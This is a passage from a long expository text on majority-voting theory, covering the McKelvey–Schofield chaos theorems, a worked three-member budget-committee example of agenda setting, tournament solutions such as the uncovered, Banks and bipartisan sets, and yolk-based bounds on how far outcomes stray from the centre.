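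A large core can also keep policy from changing when opinion does, which Miller associates with gridlock. He considers a small core best, ideally a single policy. Greenberg's guarantee is of little help here, because in many dimensions it requires near-unanimity. Crès and Ünver observe that the thresholds in constitutions and corporate charters are rarely above 70%, too low for the guarantee to apply in three or more dimensions. They suggest that ideology reduces the problem by tying many issues together, so that political competition takes place in only a few dimensions.

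The status quo can become better protected even if the written threshold stays the same. Dixon and Holden (2009) argue in *Amending the Constitution* that this has happened in the United States, where a constitutional amendment proposed by Congress needs two-thirds of each house and approval by three-quarters of the states. In their model, the growth of the voting bodies has substantially raised the effective supermajority an amendment requires.

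## The McKelvey and Schofield theorems

When the core is empty, every policy loses to some other, but the policies that beat it might all be close to it. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in a 1967 article that cycles would generally stay within a small part of the policy space and so would hardly matter. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, the article prompted a reply from the political scientist Richard McKelvey. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that cycles have no such limits.

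The theorem assumes that voters have Euclidean preferences over a space of two or more dimensions and that the core is empty. Then, for any two policies x and y, there is a finite list of policies that starts with x and ends with y, in which each policy beats the one before it. This holds even if every voter prefers x to y. Another such list leads from y back to x, so any two policies belong to a common cycle.

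By contrast, if an odd number of voters have a core policy, one policy beats another exactly when it is closer to the core, so every successful proposal moves policy inwards and no cycle is possible. In the five-voter cross from the previous section, moving the northern voter's ideal point slightly to the side is enough to create cycles that cover the whole plane.

### Why a path always exists

Feld and colleagues give a geometric argument for an odd number of voters on a plane, based on the fact that a policy x loses to the nearest point on any median line that doesn't pass through x. It also loses to points directly beyond that one, short of x's mirror image across the line, because the line halfway between x and any such point is still on x's side of the median line.

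The next step is to show that some reflection always leads outwards. The yolk is the smallest circle that intersects every median line, and its centre serves as the centre of the electorate. If the core is empty, the median lines have no common point, so the yolk's radius r is greater than zero, and at least three median lines are tangent to the circle and enclose it. Wherever x is, at least one of these three lines has x and the centre on the same side, with x at least as far from the line as the centre is. If x is at distance h from that line, reflecting it across the line raises its squared distance from the centre by 4rh, which is at least 4r² because h is at least r.

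This gain does not shrink as policy moves outwards. After k votes, the squared distance from the centre has risen by nearly 4kr² or more, so enough votes will move policy beyond any given distance.

In the last vote, a majority adopts the target. Once policy is more than 2r farther from the centre than the target is, the line halfway between them passes more than r from the centre. The median line parallel to it passes within r of the centre, so it lies on the target's side of the halfway line. A majority of the ideal points also lie on that side, which makes them closer to the target than to the current policy, so the target wins.

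### A path for the budget committee

The three members of the committee that sets changes to the school and road budgets have ideal points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), in millions, and the status quo is (1,1). The sides of this triangle are median lines, and the yolk is the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. Its centre is at about (1.17, 1.17) and its radius is about 1.17.

Suppose an agenda setter, who decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order, reflects (1,1) through the side that joins the second and third members' ideal points. The mirror image is (3,3), so the setter proposes (2.9, 2.9), just short of it. The setter then completes the path in the table with three more reflections through sides of the triangle, stopping slightly short each time. The supporters of each policy are the members who prefer it to the one in the row above.

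| Policy | Distance from (0,0) | Distance from (4,0) | Distance from (0,4) | Supporters | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | – | 0.24 |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | Second, third | 2.44 |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | First, second | 4.33 |
| (6.7, 1.0) | 6.77 | 2.88 | 7.34 | Second, third | 5.53 |
| (−6.6, 1.0) | 6.68 | 10.65 | 7.25 | First, third | 7.77 |

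After four majority decisions, the committee has cut the school budget by 6.6 million, although no member wanted any cut. All three members prefer the original policy, (1,1), so a fifth vote could restore it unanimously and complete a cycle.

The setter could also use the fifth vote to reach a different target, since any policy less than about 5.4 from the centre beats (−6.6, 1.0). For example, (0,−4), which cuts the road budget by 4 million, wins with the support of the first and second members. All three members prefer (1,1) to this policy too.

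### Beyond Euclidean preferences

Real voters may care more about one budget than another, or their preferences may follow no simple measure of distance. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) therefore dropped the Euclidean assumption. It required only that voters have continuous utility functions, so that a tiny change in policy never causes a jump in satisfaction, and that no two voters have the same preferences throughout any region, however small.

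Under these assumptions, cycles can generally be expected to cover almost the whole space. A majority path then leads from almost any policy to almost any other, including Pareto-dominated policies, for which some alternative is better for everyone. Cycles can cover less of the space only if preferences along the edge of the cyclical region meet extremely restrictive conditions. The result also applies to other voting rules, such as weighted voting without ties, under which exactly one camp can impose its choice however the voters divide into two camps.

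The 1979 theorem also undermines an obvious way to choose a winner when every policy loses to some other, which is to select the policies that a chain of majority votes can reach from every other policy. This method excludes almost nothing if virtually every policy qualifies.

### Small steps and continuous paths

McKelvey's paths can require huge jumps, such as the final proposal in the table, which moves policy by 13.3 million in one vote. In *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978), Norman Schofield asked what majorities can do through small changes. He worked with differentiable utility functions, which give each voter a well-defined direction of fastest improvement at almost every policy.

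A local cycle is one that fits into an arbitrarily small area around a policy. The budget committee has such a cycle at (1,1). The second and third members would vote to raise both budgets by 0.1 million, to (1.1, 1.1). The first and second would then cut roads back to 1, and the first and third would cut schools back to 1, returning the committee to (1,1). The same cycle would exist with changes of 0.01 million or less.

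There is no local cycle at (2.9, 2.9). From there, the direction to the first member's ideal point lies between the directions to the other two, so the first member also likes any small change that both of the others like. Every small change that wins a majority therefore brings policy closer to (0,0), and a series of such changes cannot return to its starting point. The committee can leave the area in other directions only by making a large change.

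Schofield also found conditions under which policy can follow a continuous path, with a majority in favour of each successive small change. Schofield (1984), in *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets*, proved that local cycles cannot occur if the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus two. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. It is three for the budget committee, because no member belongs to all three pairs, so the theorem rules out local cycles only on a line. With four voters, a majority needs three and the Nakamura number is four, so the theorem also rules out local cycles on a plane, where four voters always have a core.

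For simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, the formulas in McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* imply that the core is almost always empty in two or more dimensions. In three or more dimensions, cyclical policies come arbitrarily close to every point in the space, and in four or more they also form a connected region.

Claims of this kind need a definition of "almost always". When preferences are Euclidean, a researcher can draw ideal points at random and calculate the probability of a core. There is no equally natural way to draw a random utility function from all the smooth ones, so Schofield and McKelvey used a topological definition, which made the proofs much harder. Banks found errors in these proofs, and Saari later derived the exact dimensions.

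The corrections matter most for rules that require more than a simple majority. For simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, the threshold is still two dimensions. McKelvey's 1976 theorem does not depend on the faulty proofs, because it assumes that the core is empty and does not address how often this happens.

### What unlimited agenda control requires

The theorems are often read as a guide to manipulation. The forum post *agenda manipulation* explains how a committee leader who submits proposals last and chooses the order of the votes could make any budget win, though its author doubts that this would be easy in practice. Feld and colleagues list the premises behind this reading. McKelvey had recognised most of them in 1976 but did not explore them.

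The setter must know every voter's preferences, and the path in the table leaves little room for error. If the second member's ideal point were (3.8, 0) instead of (4, 0), that member would vote against the first proposal, and it would lose. A cautious setter could stop farther short of each mirror image, but would gain less distance with each vote.

Voters must also act on tiny differences. Each proposal in the table brings policy only 0.05 to 0.13 closer to each of its supporters, so all four would fail if members ignored improvements of less than 0.15. In *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, Tovey (1992) examined voters who support a change only if it brings policy closer to them by more than some threshold. If the threshold exceeds the radius of the yolk, at least one policy is unbeaten. If it exceeds twice the radius, there are no cycles, and any series of successful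 proposals ends at an unbeaten policy after a limited number of votes. In the budget committee, these two thresholds are 1.17 and 2.34. With a threshold of 3, each successful proposal would bring policy at least 0.66 closer to the centre.

These thresholds are large compared with a triangle whose shorter sides are 4 long, so mild inertia would not guarantee stability in so small a committee. In *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, Crès and Tvede (2025) instead assume that voters favour changes only within a limited range of directions. A majority equilibrium then exists in any number of dimensions if the angle that measures this range is less than 45 degrees.

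The argument also assumes that members vote sincerely. If the setter had to announce all four proposals in advance and the members looked ahead, the committee would keep (1,1), because accepting (2.9, 2.9) would lead to a final outcome of (2.9, −2.8), which the first and third members like less than the status quo. Looking ahead is much harder if the setter reveals each proposal only after the previous vote.

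The path also depends on voting on the status quo first. British and American legislatures usually vote on it last, so the final outcome must beat it directly. Of the four proposals in the table, only (2.9, 2.9) does.

Finally, the setter must be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however far apart they are. The four proposals move policy by 2.7, 5.7, 5.4 and 13.3 million. A rule that limited each change to 2 million would exclude them all. The last proposal would also be impossible if the school budget started below 6.6 million, because a budget can't be negative. McKelvey's theorem treats every point in the space as a possible policy, however extreme.

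The opposite rule, which requires proposals to be far apart, is less effective. Tovey shows that some policy is unbeaten if every proposal must differ from the current policy by more than twice the radius of the yolk. But cycles can remain among policies that are far enough apart, so a group may never reach the unbeaten one.

### How many votes a path needs

McKelvey's theorem shows that the number of votes is finite but not how large it is. The geometry gives a rough range. Feld and colleagues show that one vote can add at most 2r to policy's distance from the centre, so getting from the centre to a target ten radii away takes at least five votes. Each of the reflections described above adds almost 4r² or more to the squared distance, which is enough to reach the target in fewer than 40 votes. For the budget committee, such a target would be 11.7 million from the centre, well outside the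 triangle.

A setter may need far fewer rounds of voting when the options include payments to particular voters or districts. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote's result. With such payments available under simple majority rule, three rounds are enough for the setter's favourite policy to win from any starting point, even though the voters look ahead. Their model requires a known final round and a setter with a monopoly on proposals.

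Without that monopoly, a few votes may lead to the centre instead. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) studies a procedure in which a new proposer is drawn at random each round. If policies lie on a line and the distribution of voters is not too lopsided, the median voter's ideal point wins within a few rounds, often two. A proposer who proposes something more extreme risks a final outcome on the other side of the median, so most proposers do better by proposing the median. This result does not conflict with McKelvey's, because a line always has a core. It leaves open what random proposers would do on a plane.

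### Why "chaos" misleads

The McKelvey and Schofield results are widely known as the chaos theorem because majority voting can lead to any policy in the space. In mathematics, however, chaos usually describes a process whose rule fixes each step but whose course is extremely sensitive to where it starts. McKelvey's theorem describes which policies beat which and proves from this that certain paths exist. It includes no rule for who makes the next proposal, or whether anyone will, so it does not describe a chaotic process in this sense. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) quotes McKelvey as writing that it is "theoretically possible to design voting procedures" that end at any given point.

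The existence of a path also does not show how likely a group is to take it. The budget committee needs four carefully chosen proposals to get from (1,1) to (−6.6, 1.0), but almost any moderate proposal would bring it back in a single vote. McKelvey later worked with John Ferejohn and Edward Packel on a model in which proposals arise at random. According to Tovey's summary, they found that the current policy will often lie inside the yolk. In Gerald Kramer's model, two parties take turns proposing whatever would win the most votes against the current policy, which also moves policy towards a small central set. Both models are compatible with McKelvey's theorem because they use the same majority preferences and differ only in how proposals arise.

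Even when an unbeaten policy exists, a group may never reach it. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, give an example with four voters and five options. Four of the options form a cycle, and the fifth ties with each of them. The fifth option is therefore in the core, but a group that starts anywhere else will never reach it by majority votes. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, by contrast, study a policy space with an even number of voters, Euclidean preferences and a single core policy inside the space. They show that, under some conditions on the ideal points, a finite chain of majority votes leads to the core from every other policy, because the space contains intermediate proposals that a short list of options lacks.

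Fiorina and Shepsle objected to the inference that, because "anything can happen", politics has no regularities. In their view, "equilibria and disequilibria are properties of models", and only observation can show whether a model describes a real committee. They pointed to experiments that Fiorina and Charles Plott published in 1978, in which small groups had many opportunities to cycle but did not behave as the theorems might suggest. Fiorina and Shepsle concluded that if majority preferences alone allow almost any outcome, but real groups still produce regular ones, other features of democratic institutions must explain the regularity.

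## Tournament solutions: choosing when every option is beaten

A group whose majority preferences form a cycle still has to choose something, and some choices are easier to defend than others. In the four-option profile from the first section, every option loses to at least one other, but c is worse than b because all three voters prefer b. Theorists have proposed about a dozen rules for narrowing the choice when there is no Condorcet winner.

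A tournament is a list of options together with the majority winner of every pair, like the results of a league in which every team plays every other team once and there are no draws. If the number of voters is odd and none is indifferent between any two options, every preference profile produces a tournament. In 1953 David McGarvey proved the converse, that any pattern of wins and losses is the majority relation of some profile.

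A tournament solution is a rule that picks a set of acceptable options from every tournament, using only the wins and losses and not the options' names. Sometimes the set must contain more than one option. If a beats b, b beats d, d beats a and there are no other options, the three are in the same position, so the rule must accept all of them. *Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, 2016) surveys the main rules, and one of its examples has the same wins and losses as the four-option profile: a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a.

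### Three ways to narrow the choice

The top cycle is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. In the four-option profile, any such set that contains a must also contain d, because d beats a. It must then contain b and c, because they beat d. Starting from any other option leads to the same result, so the top cycle is {a, b, c, d}.

The top cycle is also the set of options from which a chain of wins leads to every other option. Because c beats d, d beats a, and a beats b, the top cycle includes c even though every voter prefers b to c. McKelvey's 1979 theorem implies that in a space of policies the top cycle generally excludes almost nothing.

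The uncovered set is stricter. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Here b covers c, because b beats both c and d, and c beats only d. No other option is covered, so the uncovered set is {a, b, d}. Peter Fishburn and Nicholas Miller proposed the idea independently, in 1977 and 1980. Miller's *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006) lists many later variants, but the original setting was a tournament, where ties do not arise.

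An uncovered option either beats each rival directly or beats another option that does. If y beats x but does not cover it, then x beats some option that y does not beat, and that option beats y. Option c does not meet this condition because its only chain of wins to b has three steps.

The Copeland winners are the options with the most wins. Here a and b have two wins each, and c and d have one each, so a and b are the Copeland winners. Copeland winners are always uncovered, because an option that covers another has at least one more win.

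### Choosing by lottery

The maximal lottery assigns each option a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. It comes from a game in which two players each secretly name an option. If one option beats the other, the player who named it wins a dollar from the opponent. If both name the same option, no money changes hands. When there is no Condorcet winner, a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who works out which one, so players do better by choosing at random.

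The rules are the same for both players, so neither can guarantee a positive average gain. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that each can choose probabilities for naming the options that avoid an average loss, whatever the opponent names. These probabilities are the maximal lottery. If both players use them, the game is in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy.

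For the four-option profile, let p with an option as its subscript be the probability that a player names that option. The player's average winnings against an opponent who names a, b or d are as follows.

| Opponent names | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| a | p_d − p_b − p_c |
| b | p_a − p_c − p_d |
| d | p_b + p_c − p_a |

None of these amounts can be negative, but they add up to −p_c, so p_c and all three amounts must be zero. This makes p_a, p_b and p_d equal, at one third each. A player using this lottery wins a third of a dollar on average against an opponent who names c.

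The options with positive probability form the bipartisan set, here {a, b, d}. In another version of the game, the stake is the size of the majority instead of a dollar. In this profile b beats c by three votes and every other majority is one vote, so the three amounts add up to −3p_c and the lottery is the same. In other profiles the two versions can give different probabilities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) studies the second version, which has a unique solution whenever the number of voters is odd.

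A maximal lottery is the nearest thing to a Condorcet winner that always exists. For any fixed option, on average at least as many voters prefer the result of the draw as prefer that option. But the probabilities do not measure how good each option is. Brandt and colleagues note that a rule that kept only the most probable options could reject an option because it had gained support.

### The Banks and minimal covering sets

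Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, defined a set using chains, which are lists of options in which each option beats all those after it. An option belongs to the Banks set if it heads a chain and no other option beats every member of that chain. In the four-option profile, a is in the set because it heads the chain a, b, c, and the only other option, d, loses to b and c. Option b is in the set because it heads the chain b, c, d, and d is in the set because it heads the chain d, a. The longest chain that c heads is c, d, and b beats both members, so c is not in the set.

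Every member of the Banks set is uncovered. If x heads a chain and no option beats every member of it, then each other option loses either to x or to a member of the chain that x beats. So x beats every other option in at most two steps. Banks also proved that the set has at least three members whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

Bhaskar Dutta introduced the minimal covering set in 1988. It is the smallest set of options such that any outside option would be covered if it alone were added to the set. Dutta proved that every tournament has exactly one such set. For the four-option profile it is {a, b, d}, because b covers c.

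These sets begin to differ when a fifth option is added. Suppose a larger electorate produces the same six majority results as before, but some of its members prefer c to b. The new option, e, beats b but loses to a, c and d.

| Solution | Four options | With e added |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d, e |
| Copeland winners | a, b | a |
| Uncovered set | a, b, d | a, b, c, d |
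| Banks set | a, b, d | a, b, c, d |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| Bipartisan set | a, b, d | a, b, d |

The uncovered set excludes e, because a beats both e and b, the only option that e beats. But adding e still changes the uncovered set. Since c beats e and e beats b, b no longer covers c, and c joins the set. Option c also joins the Banks set, as the head of the chain c, d, e. Whether c belongs to the minimal covering set depends only on its comparisons with a, b and d, so adding e does not change that set.

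### Where the solutions part

The bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the top cycle. The Banks set also lies inside the uncovered set. It always shares at least one option with the minimal covering set, but neither of these two sets always contains the other.

In *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, Seedig (2014) used a computer to examine every possible tournament pattern with up to ten options, about ten million in all. The table combines these results with earlier and later findings.

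| Solutions compared | Fewest options with different results | Fewest options with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle and uncovered set | 4 | Always overlap |
| Uncovered set and minimal covering set | 5 | Always overlap |
| Minimal covering set and bipartisan set | 6 | Always overlap |
| Uncovered set and Banks set | 7 | Always overlap |
| Copeland winners and minimal covering set | 4 | 8 |
| Copeland winners and Banks set | 4 | 13 |
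| Banks set and bipartisan set | 5 | Between 11 and 36 |

In the six-option case, five of the options each beat two of the other four and lose to two, and the lottery gives each a probability of one fifth. The sixth option beats two of the five and loses to three, so the lottery never selects it. But it either beats each rival directly or beats another option that does, and the minimal covering set contains all six options.

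The seven-option case shows why an uncovered option may fall outside the Banks set. Options a, b and c all beat d, and d beats e, f and g. Option d is uncovered because e beats a, f beats b and g beats c. But e, f and g form a cycle, so a chain headed by d can include only two of them. Whichever two it includes, one of a, b and c beats every option in the chain.

Jean-François Laslier's 1997 monograph on tournament solutions left open whether the Banks set and the bipartisan set could have nothing in common. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) shows that they can, using a tournament of 36 options. Nine of the options form the bipartisan set, each with a probability of one ninth. The longest chains among these nine have four members. There are 27 such chains, and for each one a different outside option beats all four members. These 27 outside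 options form the Banks set. Two rules with good arguments behind them can therefore select entirely different options from the same majority results, though Brandt and Grundbacher had to construct the example deliberately.

Copeland's rule can choose poorly because it counts a win over a weak option as much as a win over a strong one. In Seedig's example with eight options, the option with the most wins is outside both the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set.

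### Properties that bear on manipulation

Someone who wants to influence a group's choice may add or remove options, or misreport a ranking. The solutions differ in how well they withstand these tactics.

| Solution | Pareto-efficient | Independent of losing options | Resists clones | Monotonic | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland winners | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
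| Uncovered set | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banks set | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimal covering set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bipartisan set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A solution is Pareto-efficient if it never chooses an option when there is another that every voter prefers. The uncovered set is Pareto-efficient. If everyone prefers b to c, then b beats c, and any majority that prefers c to a third option also prefers b to it, so b covers c. Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved in 2014 that a tournament solution is Pareto-efficient only if its choices always lie inside the uncovered set.

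Independence of losing options means that adding or removing rejected options does not change the result. The uncovered set and the Banks set fail this test in the example with e. The Copeland rule fails it in the four-option profile, where it rejects c and d. Without c, each remaining option has one win, so d becomes a Copeland winner. Voter 1, who ranks d last, could therefore nominate c to eliminate d, even though c cannot win.

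In this example, c is a clone of b. Options are clones if no voter ranks an outside option between them. Composition-consistency, the strict form of clone resistance, requires a solution to treat each group of clones as one option and then choose the best members of the winning groups. Counted as one option, b and c form a three-way cycle with a and d, so all three options are acceptable. Since b beats c within their group, any composition-consistent solution chooses {a, b, d}. The top cycle meets only a weaker standard. Adding a clone never changes which other options it accepts, but it may accept an inferior clone, such as c. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, treat properties of this kind as barriers to strategic nomination.

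Monotonicity means that an accepted option stays accepted if it gains support against a rival and nothing else changes. All six solutions have this property. A solution that is also independent of losing options gives some protection against voters who misreport their rankings. No voter can use a false ranking to get a set in which the voter likes every option at least as much as every option in the honest result, and some strictly more. The protection is weak because most pairs of sets cannot be compared this way. It suits voters who know nothing about how the group will break a tie.

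If voters expect a chair with a fixed but unknown ranking to break ties, they can compare more pairs of sets of tied winners and so have more opportunities to manipulate. The top cycle still resists manipulation, but Brandt and Geist proved that no Pareto-efficient tournament solution does.

The Banks set is harder to compute than the other five sets, which need only routine calculations. Finding one member is easy. One goes through the options in any order and keeps each one that beats everything kept so far, and the last one kept belongs to the set. With the order a, b, c, d, this procedure keeps a and then d, so d is in the set. But deciding whether a particular option belongs to the Banks set is NP-complete, which means that no method can do it quickly in every large case unless P equals NP.

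Collecting the majority results may take more work than processing them. Suksompong (2024), in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, explains that checking for a Condorcet winner among n options never takes more than 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 comparisons, which is 34 for 20 options. Finding the Copeland winners among 20 options may take all 190 comparisons.

### Too many winners

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set do best on these tests, but a solution is of little use if it accepts nearly every option. Fey (2008) proved that when a fair coin decides every contest in a large tournament, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set almost certainly contain every option. Scott and Fey (2012), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, showed that the same is true of the minimal covering set, while the bipartisan set keeps about half the options.

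Suksompong gives a short proof for the uncovered set. For any two options x and y, a third option has a one-in-four chance of losing to x and beating y. The chance that none of the other n − 2 options does so is (3/4)ⁿ⁻². There are fewer than n² pairs, so the chance that the uncovered set leaves anything out is below n²(3/4)ⁿ⁻², or about 0.3% for 50 options. Saile and Suksompong (2018) found in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* that the top cycle and the uncovered set still tend to include every option when the odds differ between contests, as long as no contest is too one-sided.

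Tournaments based on real preferences are much simpler than coin-flip tournaments. In *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, Brandt and Seedig (2016) draw a sharp contrast between the results for coin-flip tournaments and those of empirical studies, and Seedig reports that the top cycle of a real tournament very rarely has more than three members. In almost all the American elections in Todd and Volić's collection, all six solutions would choose the Condorcet winner. There is little evidence on how large the sets chosen by these solutions would be for bills and amendments.

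Even a small cycle leaves a tie that no tournament solution can break. Some of the properties in the table also require a solution to accept more of the options. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) proves that no solution that is independent of losing options is more selective than the bipartisan set. The group therefore needs a further way to choose among the accepted options.

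### Drawing lots

One reply is to use the maximal lottery itself. In the four-option profile, it gives each voter's favourite the same chance of winning. Brandl and Brandt defend it by proving that, given some mild background conditions and an unlimited supply of possible options, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency requirements. Composition-consistency is the strict form of clone resistance. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would each accept some outcome, they also accept it when they vote together. No rule that merely picks a set of tied winners can meet both requirements, even if the first is relaxed to a weaker form of clone resistance.

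Outside politics, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes maximal lotteries for training language models. But a lottery is fair only before the draw. If the committee draws a, two of its three members would still prefer d, and they may object to being overruled by chance. Randomising also doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. In a three-way cycle, some pair of options has a combined probability of at most two thirds. Suksompong points out that if supporters of these two options can reverse the result between them, one becomes a Condorcet winner and the pair's combined probability rises to one.

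### Using the size of majorities

A group can also break a cycle by giving more weight to larger majorities. Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs rule takes the majorities in order, from largest to smallest, and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the option that loses in none of the accepted majorities. Markus Schulze's rule compares chains of wins and measures each chain's strength by its smallest majority. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

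In the cycle from the 2021 Minneapolis council election, ranked pairs accepts Arab's majority over Gordon (225 votes) and Gordon's over Worlobah (73) but rejects Worlobah's over Arab (15), so Arab wins. Arab also wins under Schulze's rule, because Arab's chain to Worlobah has a strength of 73 and Worlobah's chain to Arab has a strength of 15.

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) defend a related rule, Split Cycle, which finds the smallest majority in every cycle and discards all of these majorities at once. This always leaves at least one option undefeated. All three rules choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, and under all three, adding clones does not help or hurt the other options.

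These rules work best in large electorates. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), almost no large political election produces two majorities of exactly the same size. Small committees often produce such ties. In the four-option profile, every majority is one vote except the majority for b over c, so Split Cycle discards all but that one and leaves a, b and d tied.

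Another method separates tied options using only the wins and losses. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) scores each accepted option by how many majority results would have to change for it to lose its place. In the paper's experiments, few of the accepted options shared the highest score. The four-option profile is again too small for this to help, because reversing one majority result is enough to remove a, b or d from the uncovered set.

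### Leaving it to procedure

Many committees choose a single winner by voting on the options in some order, without using lotteries or margins. The Banks set contains exactly the options that can win a series of head-to-head votes, for some order of voting, when everyone votes with the final outcome in mind. In the four-option profile, it excludes c, but whoever sets the order can choose among a, b and d.

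## How far majority rule strays from the centre

With four options, one can find the uncovered set by checking every pair. A space of policies has infinitely many options, so theorists began by asking how far from the centre an uncovered policy can be. The limit depends on the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. This limit implies that majority voting tends to pull policy towards the centre even when the core is empty. Committees in laboratory experiments have also mostly chosen policies near the centre, though perhaps for a different reason.

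### The yolk and the four-radius bound

For the budget committee, with ideal points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle. This is the smallest circle that reaches all three sides, and it also meets every other median line, since each runs from a corner through the inside of the triangle. In a right-angled triangle, the circle's radius is half the sum of the two shorter sides minus half the longest side, here (4 + 4 − 5.66)/2, or about 1.17. The centre is at about (1.17, 1.17).

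The yolk's radius, r, is zero when a group has a core and otherwise measures how far the group is from having one. McKelvey's *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1983, published 1986) shows that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre.

The proof uses the fact, from the geometry of McKelvey's paths, that a policy beats every rival more than 2r farther from the centre than it is. The centre therefore beats everything more than 2r away. If a policy y is more than 4r from the centre, every policy within 2r of the centre beats it, so y can beat only policies more than 2r from the centre. The centre beats all of those policies and also beats y, so it covers y.

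For the budget committee, the 4r bound is 4.69. The policy (−6.6, 1.0), which the agenda setter reached in four votes, is 7.77 from the centre and so is covered. The bound adds little here, because uncovered policies are always Pareto-efficient and so lie in the triangle, where no point is more than 3.06 from the centre. It becomes useful when the yolk is small compared with the spread of ideal points. The bound is also loose, as Miller and Godfrey (2008) report in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* that the uncovered set typically extends only about 2r to 2.5r from the centre.

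McKelvey also showed that three different institutions lead to uncovered policies: two candidates competing for a large electorate, members of a small committee cooperating, and legislators who look ahead while voting on an agenda they made themselves. A candidate who takes a covered position, for example, could switch to the policy that covers it and do at least as well against any opponent, and better against some. But none of these institutions resembles a lone agenda setter facing voters who think only about the next vote, which is the case where a sequence of votes can lead to any policy.

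### Moving inwards and outwards

Even a lone agenda setter can move policy toward the centre much more easily than away from it. Feld and colleagues show that a single proposal can bring any policy outside the yolk inside it. If the status quo is more than twice the yolk's radius from the centre, the centre itself wins in one vote. The setter can reach any policy closer to the centre than the status quo in at most two votes.

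A single vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre of the yolk, where r is the yolk's radius. For the budget committee, 2r is 2.34. Moving from (1,1) to (−6.6, 1.0) adds 7.53 to the distance from the centre, so the setter's four votes were the fewest possible. If the yolk had the same centre but were a tenth as wide, the same move would take at least 33 votes.

To move policy nearly 2r farther from the centre in one vote, the setter must propose something on the far side of the yolk. A fast path outward therefore swings back and forth across the space in ever larger jumps. Formal rules or informal norms may forbid such jumps. The table shows what Feld and colleagues calculate for a yolk of radius 1 when no proposal may be more than 6 units from current policy.

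| Distance from centre before the vote | Greatest distance after it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

These figures follow from the fact that a vote that moves policy by a distance s can raise the squared distance from the centre by at most 2rs. If the budget committee allowed changes of no more than 2 million at a time, getting to (−6.6, 1.0) would take at least 13 votes, if a path existed at all. Feld and colleagues suspect that on a plane any cap on the size of changes eventually stops outward movement, but they did not try to prove it.

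McKelvey's theorem distinguishes groups only by whether they have a core. On this account, by contrast, the difference is a matter of degree, and a group that just misses having a core should behave much like one that has a core.

### Larger groups usually have smaller yolks

Craig Tovey proved that the expected radius of the yolk falls towards zero as a group grows, if its members' ideal points are a random sample from a population with a well-defined centre. Such a centre is a point with half of the population on either side of every line through it. The theorem does not show how fast the yolk shrinks, so David Koehler and later Simon Hug measured this by computer, drawing ideal points at random from a square with sides of 10. The table lists their averages, as Miller and Godfrey report them, alongside the area of the circle given by McKelvey's bound.

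| Voters | Average radius of the yolk | Area within four radii, as a share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 51 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 75 | 0.44 | 10% |
| 701 to 1,001 | 0.175 | 1.5% |
| 2,001 (one sample) | 0.10 | 0.5% |

Miller and Godfrey's own 670 samples show a similar decline above about seven voters. Below that number, the size of the yolk varies greatly between samples.

Adding voters does not necessarily shrink the yolk if their ideal points have no well-defined centre. Suppose there are three equally large parties, and each party's members have ideal points close to a different corner of the budget triangle. Every side of the triangle is then close to a median line, however many members each party has, so the yolk stays about as large as with three voters. A big parliament with a few tight blocs may therefore leave an agenda setter almost as much room to steer the outcome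 as a small committee would.

Most laboratory committees have five members. Theory restricts such small groups least, so if majority voting does wander, it ought to show there.

### Laboratory committees with and without a core

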